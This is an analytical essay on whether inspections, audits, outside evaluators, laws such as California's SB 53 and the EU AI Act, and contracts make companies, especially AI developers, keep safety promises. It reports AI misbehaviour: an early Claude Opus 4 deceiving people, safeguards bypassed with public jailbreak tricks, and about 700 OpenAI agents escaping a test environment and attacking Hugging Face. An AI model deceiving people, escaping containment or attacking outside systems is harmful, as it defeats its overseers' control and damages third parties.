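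Government inspection seems to help companies keep even those promises that the law doesn't require. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities followed through on promises to police themselves more often when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. The attention to competitors may matter because a company can then expect its rivals to behave too, as in an assurance game.

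But organizations were also more likely to follow through when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. A company under threat may promise whatever will make the threat go away. The ones that volunteered may also have been more committed from the start, which would again be self-selection. Either way, a promise made under threat is a poor guide to what a company will do. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises, so self-policing worked worst where it was most needed. Short and Toffel conclude that it can't replace ordinary enforcement.

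### Nuclear operators and Facebook

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 convinced American nuclear companies that one operator's accident could ruin them all. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations by the end of that year. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other operators, inspect each plant about every two years. The institute grades the plants and shows the grades to a meeting of chief executives, so a badly run plant embarrasses its owner in front of the rest of the industry. The companies' mutual insurer requires membership in the institute and can charge more to insure a plant with a bad grade.

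The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also shut a plant down. According to King and Lenox, the institute had twice shown its own assessment of a plant to the commission, and one of those disclosures led to a shutdown. Peer pressure alone could be slow. The institute had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the commission closed it in 1987, after learning that operators were sleeping on duty.

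Joseph Rees, who wrote a detailed study of the institute, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. He called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". But the evidence for the institute's success is weaker than the evidence on Responsible Care. Researchers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the institute, because all the nuclear operators joined, leaving no nonmembers to compare them with, and the commission tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island.

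Facebook also had outside assessors and a regulator, with much worse results. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had accused the company of breaking its privacy promises to users. In a settlement that became final in August 2012, Facebook agreed to run a privacy program and to have an independent professional assess it every two years for 20 years. Facebook picked and paid the assessor, the accounting firm PwC, though the FTC had to approve the choice.

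In 2014, an academic's personality quiz on Facebook gathered data on as many as 87 million people. Most had never taken the quiz but were friends of someone who had. The academic passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, against Facebook's rules. PwC's report for the two years to February 2015 found that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. In December 2015, The Guardian reported the misuse, and Facebook asked for the data to be deleted. PwC's next report, for the two years to February 2017, was also favorable. The scandal broke a year later because a former employee of Cambridge Analytica talked to journalists.

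The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 and changed the rules for assessments. Assessors must now gather and test evidence themselves rather than rely mainly on what managers say, and the FTC can remove those who do a poor job. The fine was a record for a privacy case, but it was about 9 percent of Facebook's revenue for the previous year, and the company's shares rose when news of it leaked.

### Who pays, who checks and what failure costs

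| Arrangement | Who hired the checker | Who tested the checker's work | What failure could cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | Almost nobody | Closure, mainly for extreme pollution | 29% of readings falsely showed compliance |
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers, with a central fund | Engineers, who repeated a fifth of readings | The same | About 5% did |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | No outside checker | Nobody | Expulsion, never used | Members polluted more than equivalent plants |
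| Responsible Care from 2005 | The member company | Accreditation bodies | Loss of the certificate | No detectable effect |
| Nuclear institute | All operators together | The regulator, through its own inspections | Higher premiums or a shutdown | Apparently safer plants, but no comparison group |
| Facebook, 2012 order | Facebook, with the FTC's approval | The FTC, mostly by reading reports | A fine, years later | Favorable reports during the misuse |

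The nuclear industry funds the institute that inspects it, so industry funding doesn't necessarily make an inspector ineffective. It seems to matter more whether a company can replace a strict inspector with a lenient one. A factory in Gujarat could do this under the old system, but a single nuclear operator can't. A regulator approved Facebook's assessor, but this didn't solve the problem, perhaps because the assessor could still rely on what the company said about itself.

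These features also depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, Gujarat's auditors could have kept the extra money from a higher fee without doing better work, and repeat measurements would have done less if factories could still choose a lenient auditor. The old system also had severe penalties, but the regulator couldn't use the audits to impose them because the readings were unreliable. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King adds that successful programs also give members a forum for revising the rules as conditions change.

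For AI, measurement is a serious obstacle to copying Gujarat. An engineer can repeat a smoke reading two weeks later and compare it with a legal limit. Tests for dangerous abilities have no such limit, and Anthropic's biology tests left the company unsure how dangerous its own models were. It's difficult to reward an auditor for accuracy when nobody knows the right answer. King and Lenox similarly thought their own research on the chemical industry would be almost impossible in many industries that governments measure less closely.

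Gujarat also had hundreds of similar factories and dozens of audit firms, which made random assignment practical. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and an auditor may need months to understand one of them. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business, but these also give auditor and client time to become friendly.

The nuclear industry is a closer match to AI in one respect, because its institute guards against rare disasters that would hurt every company. But regulation limited competition among operators, so a careful operator had little reason to fear losing customers to a careless one. AI companies do have that fear. Nuclear plants also change slowly enough for an inspection every two years to be useful, while AI developers may release several models in that time.

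Another difference is that an AI company can usually rewrite its own safety framework, whereas a factory in Gujarat couldn't raise the legal limit on pollution and Facebook couldn't rewrite the FTC's order. After a rewrite, the AI company's auditor would check the new version. An audit could therefore catch a company whose practice has drifted from its promise, or whose promise was only for show, but it couldn't stop the company from openly making a weaker promise.

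## Outside checks on AI developers

The first outsiders to test the most capable AI models did so at the companies' invitation, and companies can still refuse outside testers. Governments can now enforce some safety requirements by law. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that manage severe risks badly.

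### Testing by invitation

METR, a nonprofit in California, measures the length and difficulty of the tasks a model can complete by itself. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models for dangerous abilities and tries to get past their safeguards. Neither can require a developer to provide a model, so the developer decides whether they get access, to which version, for how long, and whether they can read the model's reasoning.

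Companies were slow to give governments access to their models. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading companies agreed to let governments test models before release. The following April, Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta hadn't yet given the British institute that access. Several companies have since provided it.

Developers can also influence what evaluators publish. METR doesn't take payment for its evaluations, so it avoids the main weakness of Gujarat's old audits. But it disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, because METR had seen confidential information. An evaluator also knows that a developer may not invite it back. It can still speak about developers in general terms. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, METR told Congress that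 many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

Outside tests have changed products. In 2025, Apollo Research found that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 deceived people so readily that Apollo advised against releasing it, even to Anthropic's staff. Anthropic published this advice in its report on the model, said it had largely fixed the problem, and released a later version. Anthropic's own tests had given similar results, so it might have fixed the problem anyway. Later that year, a US government center found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day, though the product was already on sale.

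Some findings have led to less change. In 2024, the British and American AI safety institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. In most cases, the American institute got past the built-in safeguards it tested by using publicly known tricks. Anthropic released the model in October, and the institutes published their report four weeks later.

There seems to be no public case in which an outside evaluator stopped a developer from releasing a model it still wanted to release. Private warnings may have delayed some releases, so the public record could understate evaluators' influence. But evaluators can only advise, and many developers haven't promised much internal checking either. Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored got zero for internal audit.

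### From published text to legal duty

California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. If they make a material change to it, they must publish the new text with a justification within 30 days. They also can't make materially misleading statements about whether they are following the framework. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue.

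SB 53 leaves most of the framework's content to the developer. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). A company that finds its own rule inconvenient can't simply ignore it, but it can replace the rule and explain why afterwards, without the long delay that Kydland and Prescott wanted before a rule change takes effect.

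According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, the law is designed this way because developers have much of the expertise. It lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence so that government bodies can check it. The report adds that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped this requirement. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

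In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, for two and a half days. California's SB 53 didn't cover the incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Its duty to report a loss of control applies mainly when someone dies or is injured. In August, OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company may have changed its mind about the danger. It may also have expected stricter rules anyway and preferred ones that would bind its competitors too.

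The European Union's AI Act goes further, because it requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce severe risks regardless of their own policies. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done. Meta refused, though the Act still applies to it. Signatories must send the Commission's AI Office their frameworks and every update, with a changelog explaining it. Every framework must cover four risks: loss of human control, harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under the code, outside evaluators should generally take part in testing. But developers still choose how much risk they will accept, and much of what they send to the AI Office stays private.

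Two older and broader kinds of law also matter, because they treat a company's public statements as something its customers may rely on.

| Law | What breaks it | Who can act | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Departing from one's own framework, or misleading people about it | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Failing to assess and reduce severe risks | The European Commission | Up to 3% of yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher; limits on a model's sale or its withdrawal |
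| California's Unfair Competition Law | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | State and some local prosecutors, or private parties who lost money or property | Court orders; for prosecutors, also up to $2,500 per violation |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Unfair or deceptive practices | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Usually a binding order first, then fines for breaking it |

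The maximum fines differ enormously. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year. At that rate, the company would take in enough to cover a $1 million fine in about 26 minutes and a fine of 3 percent of its yearly revenue in 11 days. The total fine under SB 53 depends heavily on what counts as one violation, which Stelling and colleagues consider legally unclear.

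### A reason to promise less

SB 53 penalizes developers for breaking promises but not for declining to make them. A developer that writes a strict and precise framework therefore takes on legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids, and its lawyers can reasonably advise it to keep ambitious promises out of the document that the state will enforce.

Anthropic's case is the best evidence that this has happened. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, calls the legal document "significantly thinner" and says it sets out tiers of risk without binding the company to particular protections. The detailed commitments stayed in the voluntary policy. Zhu notes that the legal document has a changelog covering four versions up to July 2026, but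 that Anthropic withdrew the three earlier texts from the hosting site. Readers therefore can't check the company's account of its changes by comparing the versions.

SB 53 probably didn't cause Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause, although the decision came less than two months after the law took effect. The promise was in the voluntary policy, which Karnofsky had begun pushing to rewrite before the law passed. The two documents are better evidence that Anthropic wanted to limit what the state could enforce than that the law made it less careful. Companies were already loosening their frameworks in 2024 and 2025, before the law applied.

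In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, also separate from its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. In this case, the legal text promises more in at least one respect, because it commits OpenAI to rate each new model's risk in four categories, including loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess in that way. The four categories match those in the EU's code. This suggests that a company may write a thin framework when it chooses the contents itself, but when a regulator sets the minimum, it will cover a risk it might have left out.

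Gallagher wants someone other than the developers to write that minimum. She points to financial accounting, in which a private board of experts sets the rules for American companies and a federal regulator oversees the board. She argues that an auditor who checked Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably pass the company, because the framework is easy to satisfy. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has argued instead that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Both could be right, since a rule about which risks to assess should go out of date more slowly than a rule about which test to use.

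### Accusations under SB 53

The first public accusation came less than six weeks after the law took effect. On February 10, 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cyberattack capability. According to the Midas Project, that rating also required protections in case the model acted against OpenAI's intentions.

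OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It had meant those protections to apply only if a model could also work by itself for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, two outside commentators, thought the wording was clear. OpenAI may have reinterpreted its commitment for convenience, as Schelling described, or it may have made an honest drafting mistake. No independent body was responsible for settling the question before the model went on sale.

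In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times in 2026. OpenAI had promised in May to assign each new model a risk tier in each of four categories, but its reports on GPT-5.6 Preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra didn't contain any tiers, Forlini reported. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It said it had tested the models under its Preparedness Framework, and that the newer document explained how its practices met legal requirements. That doesn't explain the missing tiers, unless OpenAI assigned them privately and reads its promise as allowing that. The maximum fine would be $12 million if a court counted each of the twelve missing tiers as a violation, or $3 million if it counted one violation per model.

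The Midas Project relies on public documents, so it works best when a company has made a promise specific enough for outsiders to check. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI said it wouldn't release a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK honesty test. A week later, it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model built for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just under the limit.

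Neither the February nor the September accusation seems to have led to a public case under SB 53 so far. At the end of September, the California Attorney General said his office was monitoring compliance with state law across the AI industry (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026), so it may still bring one.

### Lawsuits and investigations over escaped agents

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, not SB 53. California alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested dangerous models under strict control, while it failed to follow its internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI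 says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

If the state can prove this, it would show that the company gradually stopped following a rule that remained in writing. It would also mean that a company can be liable for a voluntary safety promise it left out of its legal framework, because customers could have relied on the promise. Companies would then benefit less from keeping two documents, but they would have another reason to say less in public.

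The state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000. But California courts can also count misleading statements as violations, which is how penalties against Johnson & Johnson reached $302 million in a case about medical implants. Court orders could matter more than either sum because they might dictate how OpenAI contains its tests.

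The admission shows that legal powers can reveal incidents a company hasn't published. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, according to the complaint. It may have considered the others too minor to publish, but outsiders couldn't judge that without knowing they existed. The state says OpenAI still refused to describe every incident it knew about, and answered its subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

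A coalition of 15 states demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems. Unlike the state, the groups must show that the companies' conduct cost them money or property.

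The FTC is investigating whether Anthropic and OpenAI broke consumer protection law. CBS News reported in October that the agency had confirmed sending subpoenas to both, and Axios later reported that it was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC doesn't appear to have accused either company of a violation. Even if it did, the usual result would be an order like the one Facebook accepted in 2012, which did little until the FTC enforced it seven years later.

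In Europe, both companies first gave the AI Office documents about the summer's incidents voluntarily. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarized in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The requests to leading developers ask about outside evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't escape.

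The Commission hasn't opened formal proceedings. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that it was still assessing the two companies' replies as of December 6. Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings to start in December or January. The AI Act's exemption for research complicates any case, because the agents escaped during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking say the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk, but some lawyers doubt that the law reaches that far.

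### Whether any check has held a limit

Showing that a check held a limit in place requires a case in which a developer wanted to loosen or ignore the limit and the check prevented it. None of the legal powers has clearly done that yet. SB 53 is eleven months old and the Commission's enforcement powers are four months old, so the lack of a fine is weak evidence of whether they will work. They may already deter companies in ways that outsiders can't see, such as when a lawyer persuades a company to run a test it had planned to skip.

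Outside testing has a longer record and better, though narrower, evidence behind it. It has helped developers find and repair weak safeguards. This works when the developer wants the safeguard to succeed, so testing guards against mistakes more than against the temptation to drop a safeguard. A company that has decided to drop one can keep the evaluator out or overrule it.

Legal investigations have made failures harder to hide, but the California subpoena has not yet led to a penalty. The missing risk tiers could be the clearest test of whether California will penalize violations of SB 53, because checking for them requires no secret information and little technical judgment. If California doesn't enforce even the promise about risk tiers, developers will have less reason to take vaguer promises seriously. The Commission can impose a larger fine, but if the research exemption covers tests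 before release, it may be unable to fine a developer for the kind of failure that prompted its inquiry.

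## Contracts and company charters

A company can write a limit into a contract, so that a customer has to accept it to get the product. Anthropic's terms for the US military contained two such limits. In late February 2026, the same week it dropped its promise to pause training, Anthropic refused to give up either limit and lost the military as a customer.

### The terms Anthropic wouldn't drop

US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave commercial customers, allowing the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But the terms always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could identify and attack a target by itself. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, accepted these limits for two years. In July 2025, it signed an agreement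 with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits and couldn't see how the military used Claude. Anthropic might never have learned of a breach.

In the fall of 2025, the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a new term allowing "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording to be included in every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law didn't account for what AI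 could do with information about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say in military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that Anthropic had offered to make exceptions only if the Pentagon called to ask permission in real time. If that is accurate, refusing was reasonable, since an officer under attack can't wait for a company's permission. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage terms.

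On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products could endanger national security. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential. Amodei refused on February 26.

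The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He formally applied the label on March 3. The following morning, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### One dispute, two rulings

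Hegseth had used two laws, and Congress had assigned challenges under one of them to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts and got opposite results.

| | District court, August 27, 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A narrower procurement law for national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
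| Who counts as a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or "subvert" a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "manipulate" a product |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Unlawful | Any error was harmless |
| Result | Struck down this label, the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Upheld the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain |

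Lin relied heavily on the order of events. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance while the restrictions were in force, and its records contained no mention of a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. In his memo justifying the label, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms wouldn't have spared Anthropic the label, which made it hard to argue that the refusal alone had caused it.

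She also rejected the claim that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. Once the Pentagon has a model, Anthropic can't access it, change it or shut it down. To update Claude, the company has to supply a new model, which the Pentagon tests before using.

The D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) saw the risk in new models, because Anthropic shapes each version through training and the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever. According to the opinion, restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from doing work for government users more than once. Lin had considered one such incident, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and found no sign that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved it.

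The appeals judges also cited a dispute over an overseas operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation, from media reports in the court record, as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role, and Michael took the question as a sign that the company might disable its software. Before the Pentagon applied the label, Amodei told it that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

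The outcome depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took the verb to mean skillfully control, with no bad motive required. A supplier that trains its model to refuse certain tasks manipulates it in that sense, however good its reasons. Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that the verb appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so Congress must have meant deliberate, deceptive acts. Anthropic had openly stated its restrictions in a contract that the Pentagon signed.

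Henderson's reading seems to fit the law's purpose better, though "any person" is broader than "adversary", the term in the older law. The majority's definition could cover almost any software supplier that enforces its license. As a second safeguard, the law requires the secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the majority let Hegseth make "a clean break" rather than examine each use of Claude, so that safeguard may offer little protection. CCIA, a technology trade group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, warns that the decision leaves other contractors unsure which of their terms are safe.

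Both rulings can stand because they apply different definitions. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. Anthropic can therefore sell to civilian agencies, and military contractors can use Claude in unrelated work, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. The findings about motive are harder to reconcile. The government told the appeals court that the two labels were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). But the same official made both decisions at the same time and relied largely on the same memo.

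On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court hadn't decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive.

### A buyer who can go elsewhere

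Even Lin's ruling doesn't protect the limits. She wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, and Anthropic never disputed this. A company's contract can restrict how customers use its product, but not how they use a competitor's. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just told staff that OpenAI shared Anthropic's two limits.

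Changing suppliers took longer. In March, the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days, a period that ended in early September. On September 11, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the classified work was still due to move. A supplier's bargaining power probably lasts about as long as the customer needs to switch. That power can make a sudden break inconvenient, but it can't stop a customer that is willing to plan ahead from leaving.

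The Pentagon could also do more harm to Anthropic than an ordinary customer could. If it had only canceled the agreement, Anthropic would have lost at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, because other customers would have had to leave too. The measures punished Anthropic for keeping its promise, whereas penalties normally give a company a reason to keep one. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the next supplier will know before it negotiates that it could be punished in the same way.

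The theory of time inconsistency doesn't easily explain Anthropic's refusal, because keeping the promise had become expensive and nobody could force the company to do so. According to Lin's order, Anthropic's position was that dropping the limits would erode its founding purpose. The company may also have expected to gain by refusing, since a public surrender would have damaged trust among staff and customers, and the size of the eventual penalty wasn't yet clear. But it faced a specific threat and had three days to consider it.

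The refusal may not have prevented any harm. If Claude isn't reliable enough to choose targets, competing models probably aren't either, and the Pentagon can now use them instead. The dispute may still have improved the terms competitors accepted. The Pentagon had asked for all lawful uses without exception, but the terms OpenAI and Google later described mention the same two subjects Anthropic had raised.

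### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only model-maker to refuse the "all lawful use" standard. The others' terms still differ, though outsiders can see only parts of them. Biddle obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, on the July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each company agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage", for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". All four agreements also provide for information sharing between the company and the Pentagon. But the only contract for classified networks in the documents is OpenAI's, so most of the comparison relies on what the companies and news outlets have disclosed.

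| Company | What the terms rule out | Does this go beyond existing law? | Who decides whether a use is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (the Pentagon rejected these) | Mass surveillance of Americans; lethal autonomous warfare | Yes | Anthropic could object, but couldn't see the use |
| OpenAI | Deliberate domestic surveillance; autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | On surveillance, partly; on weapons, hardly | The Pentagon at first, though OpenAI runs its own safeguards and can end the contract |
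| Google | Domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight", reportedly | Unclear | The Pentagon, reportedly |
| xAI | Nothing it has made public | No | The Pentagon |

The excerpts OpenAI published from its agreement with the Pentagon include a clause that bars the Pentagon from letting OpenAI's models direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't ban autonomous weapons, so the clause doesn't ban them either. However, OpenAI said the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, which would stop the Pentagon from loosening the clause by rewriting its directive.

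The surveillance clause also began as a list of laws the Pentagon already had to obey. After several days of criticism, Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI announced stronger wording. The new text bans deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers. This adds a real limit, because American agencies have often bought data they would otherwise have needed a warrant to collect. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency couldn't use its services without a further change to the agreement. But a ban on deliberate surveillance could still allow collection that the Pentagon considers incidental.

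OpenAI argues that its arrangement protects more than Anthropic's did because it doesn't rely on wording alone. OpenAI provides the models only through the cloud, runs its own safeguards and involves staff with security clearances. If this works as described, OpenAI can see more than Anthropic could, and it can end the agreement if the Pentagon breaks it. In an internal memo that became public in March, Amodei dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater". His opinion is weak evidence by itself, since he was writing about a competitor that had just taken his customer. Outsiders can't check either company's account because the work is classified.

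Google's terms appear to be weaker. The Information reported in April that Google and the Pentagon had agreed that Gemini "should not be used for" the two purposes without appropriate human oversight, but that Google had no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Google also reportedly agreed to help adjust its safety filters when the government asked. Such terms state a preference more than they set a limit, because the Pentagon decides in practice what counts as "appropriate" oversight.

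### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Suppliers sometimes enforce their terms against a military customer. In August 2025, The Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had stored recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that a review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and that the company had disabled some of the storage and AI services that a unit of Israel's defense ministry was using.

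Microsoft learned this only through the journalists. It had announced in May that an earlier review found no evidence that its products had been used to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft doesn't read its customers' data, so even the second review relied on its own business records, such as those showing how much storage the ministry was using. Employees had protested for months, and Microsoft had fired several of them. In the earlier inequality, the chance of detection was low until someone leaked the information, and then enforcement was quick.

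Enforcement was also fairly cheap for Microsoft, which cut off particular services but kept the Israeli military as a customer for others, including cybersecurity. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings within days of the first article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Like Anthropic, Microsoft kept its product out of the forbidden use but probably didn't stop the use.

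### Promises in ownership and governance

A company can also give someone the power to overrule its managers, or make a safety condition part of a sale or investment. The promise then depends less on customers and more on whether the people with that power want to use it and how easily others can take it away.

| Arrangement | Who can enforce it | Who can amend it | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
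| DeepMind's conditions for its sale to Google, 2014 | Probably only the parties to the sale | The same parties | Yes, and the military condition didn't hold |
| OpenAI's clause with Microsoft on artificial general intelligence, 2019 | OpenAI and Microsoft | The two companies together | No; they bargained it away |
| State conditions on OpenAI's restructuring, 2025 | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | OpenAI, with the attorneys general | Not in public |
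| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, 2023 | Anthropic, and groups of large, long-standing shareholders | Trustees and the company, or a large enough majority of shareholders | It has chosen directors, but no public conflict has arisen |

**DeepMind.** When Google bought the London AI company DeepMind in 2014, the founders got it to agree not to use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes and to set up an ethics board. In 2019, The Economist's magazine 1843 reported that a signed agreement would also give the board control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Google never published the agreement or named the board's members. DeepMind spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

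By 2024, about 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter asking Google to stop supplying its technology to militaries. They could appeal to the original promise but had no way to enforce it. Demis Hassabis, one of the founders who had asked for the condition, had changed his mind by 2025, when he co-wrote the post in which Google replaced its public principles on weapons. Gemini, which his division builds, now runs on the Pentagon's platform. Schelling's warning about renegotiation applies here in an extreme form, because the founders, who were best placed to insist on the condition, became executives at the company it was supposed to restrain.

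**OpenAI and Microsoft.** OpenAI began as a nonprofit and in 2019 set up a profit-making arm to raise money. Microsoft invested that year, but its rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had built it. The aim was to keep the most powerful systems under the control of a body that didn't answer to investors.

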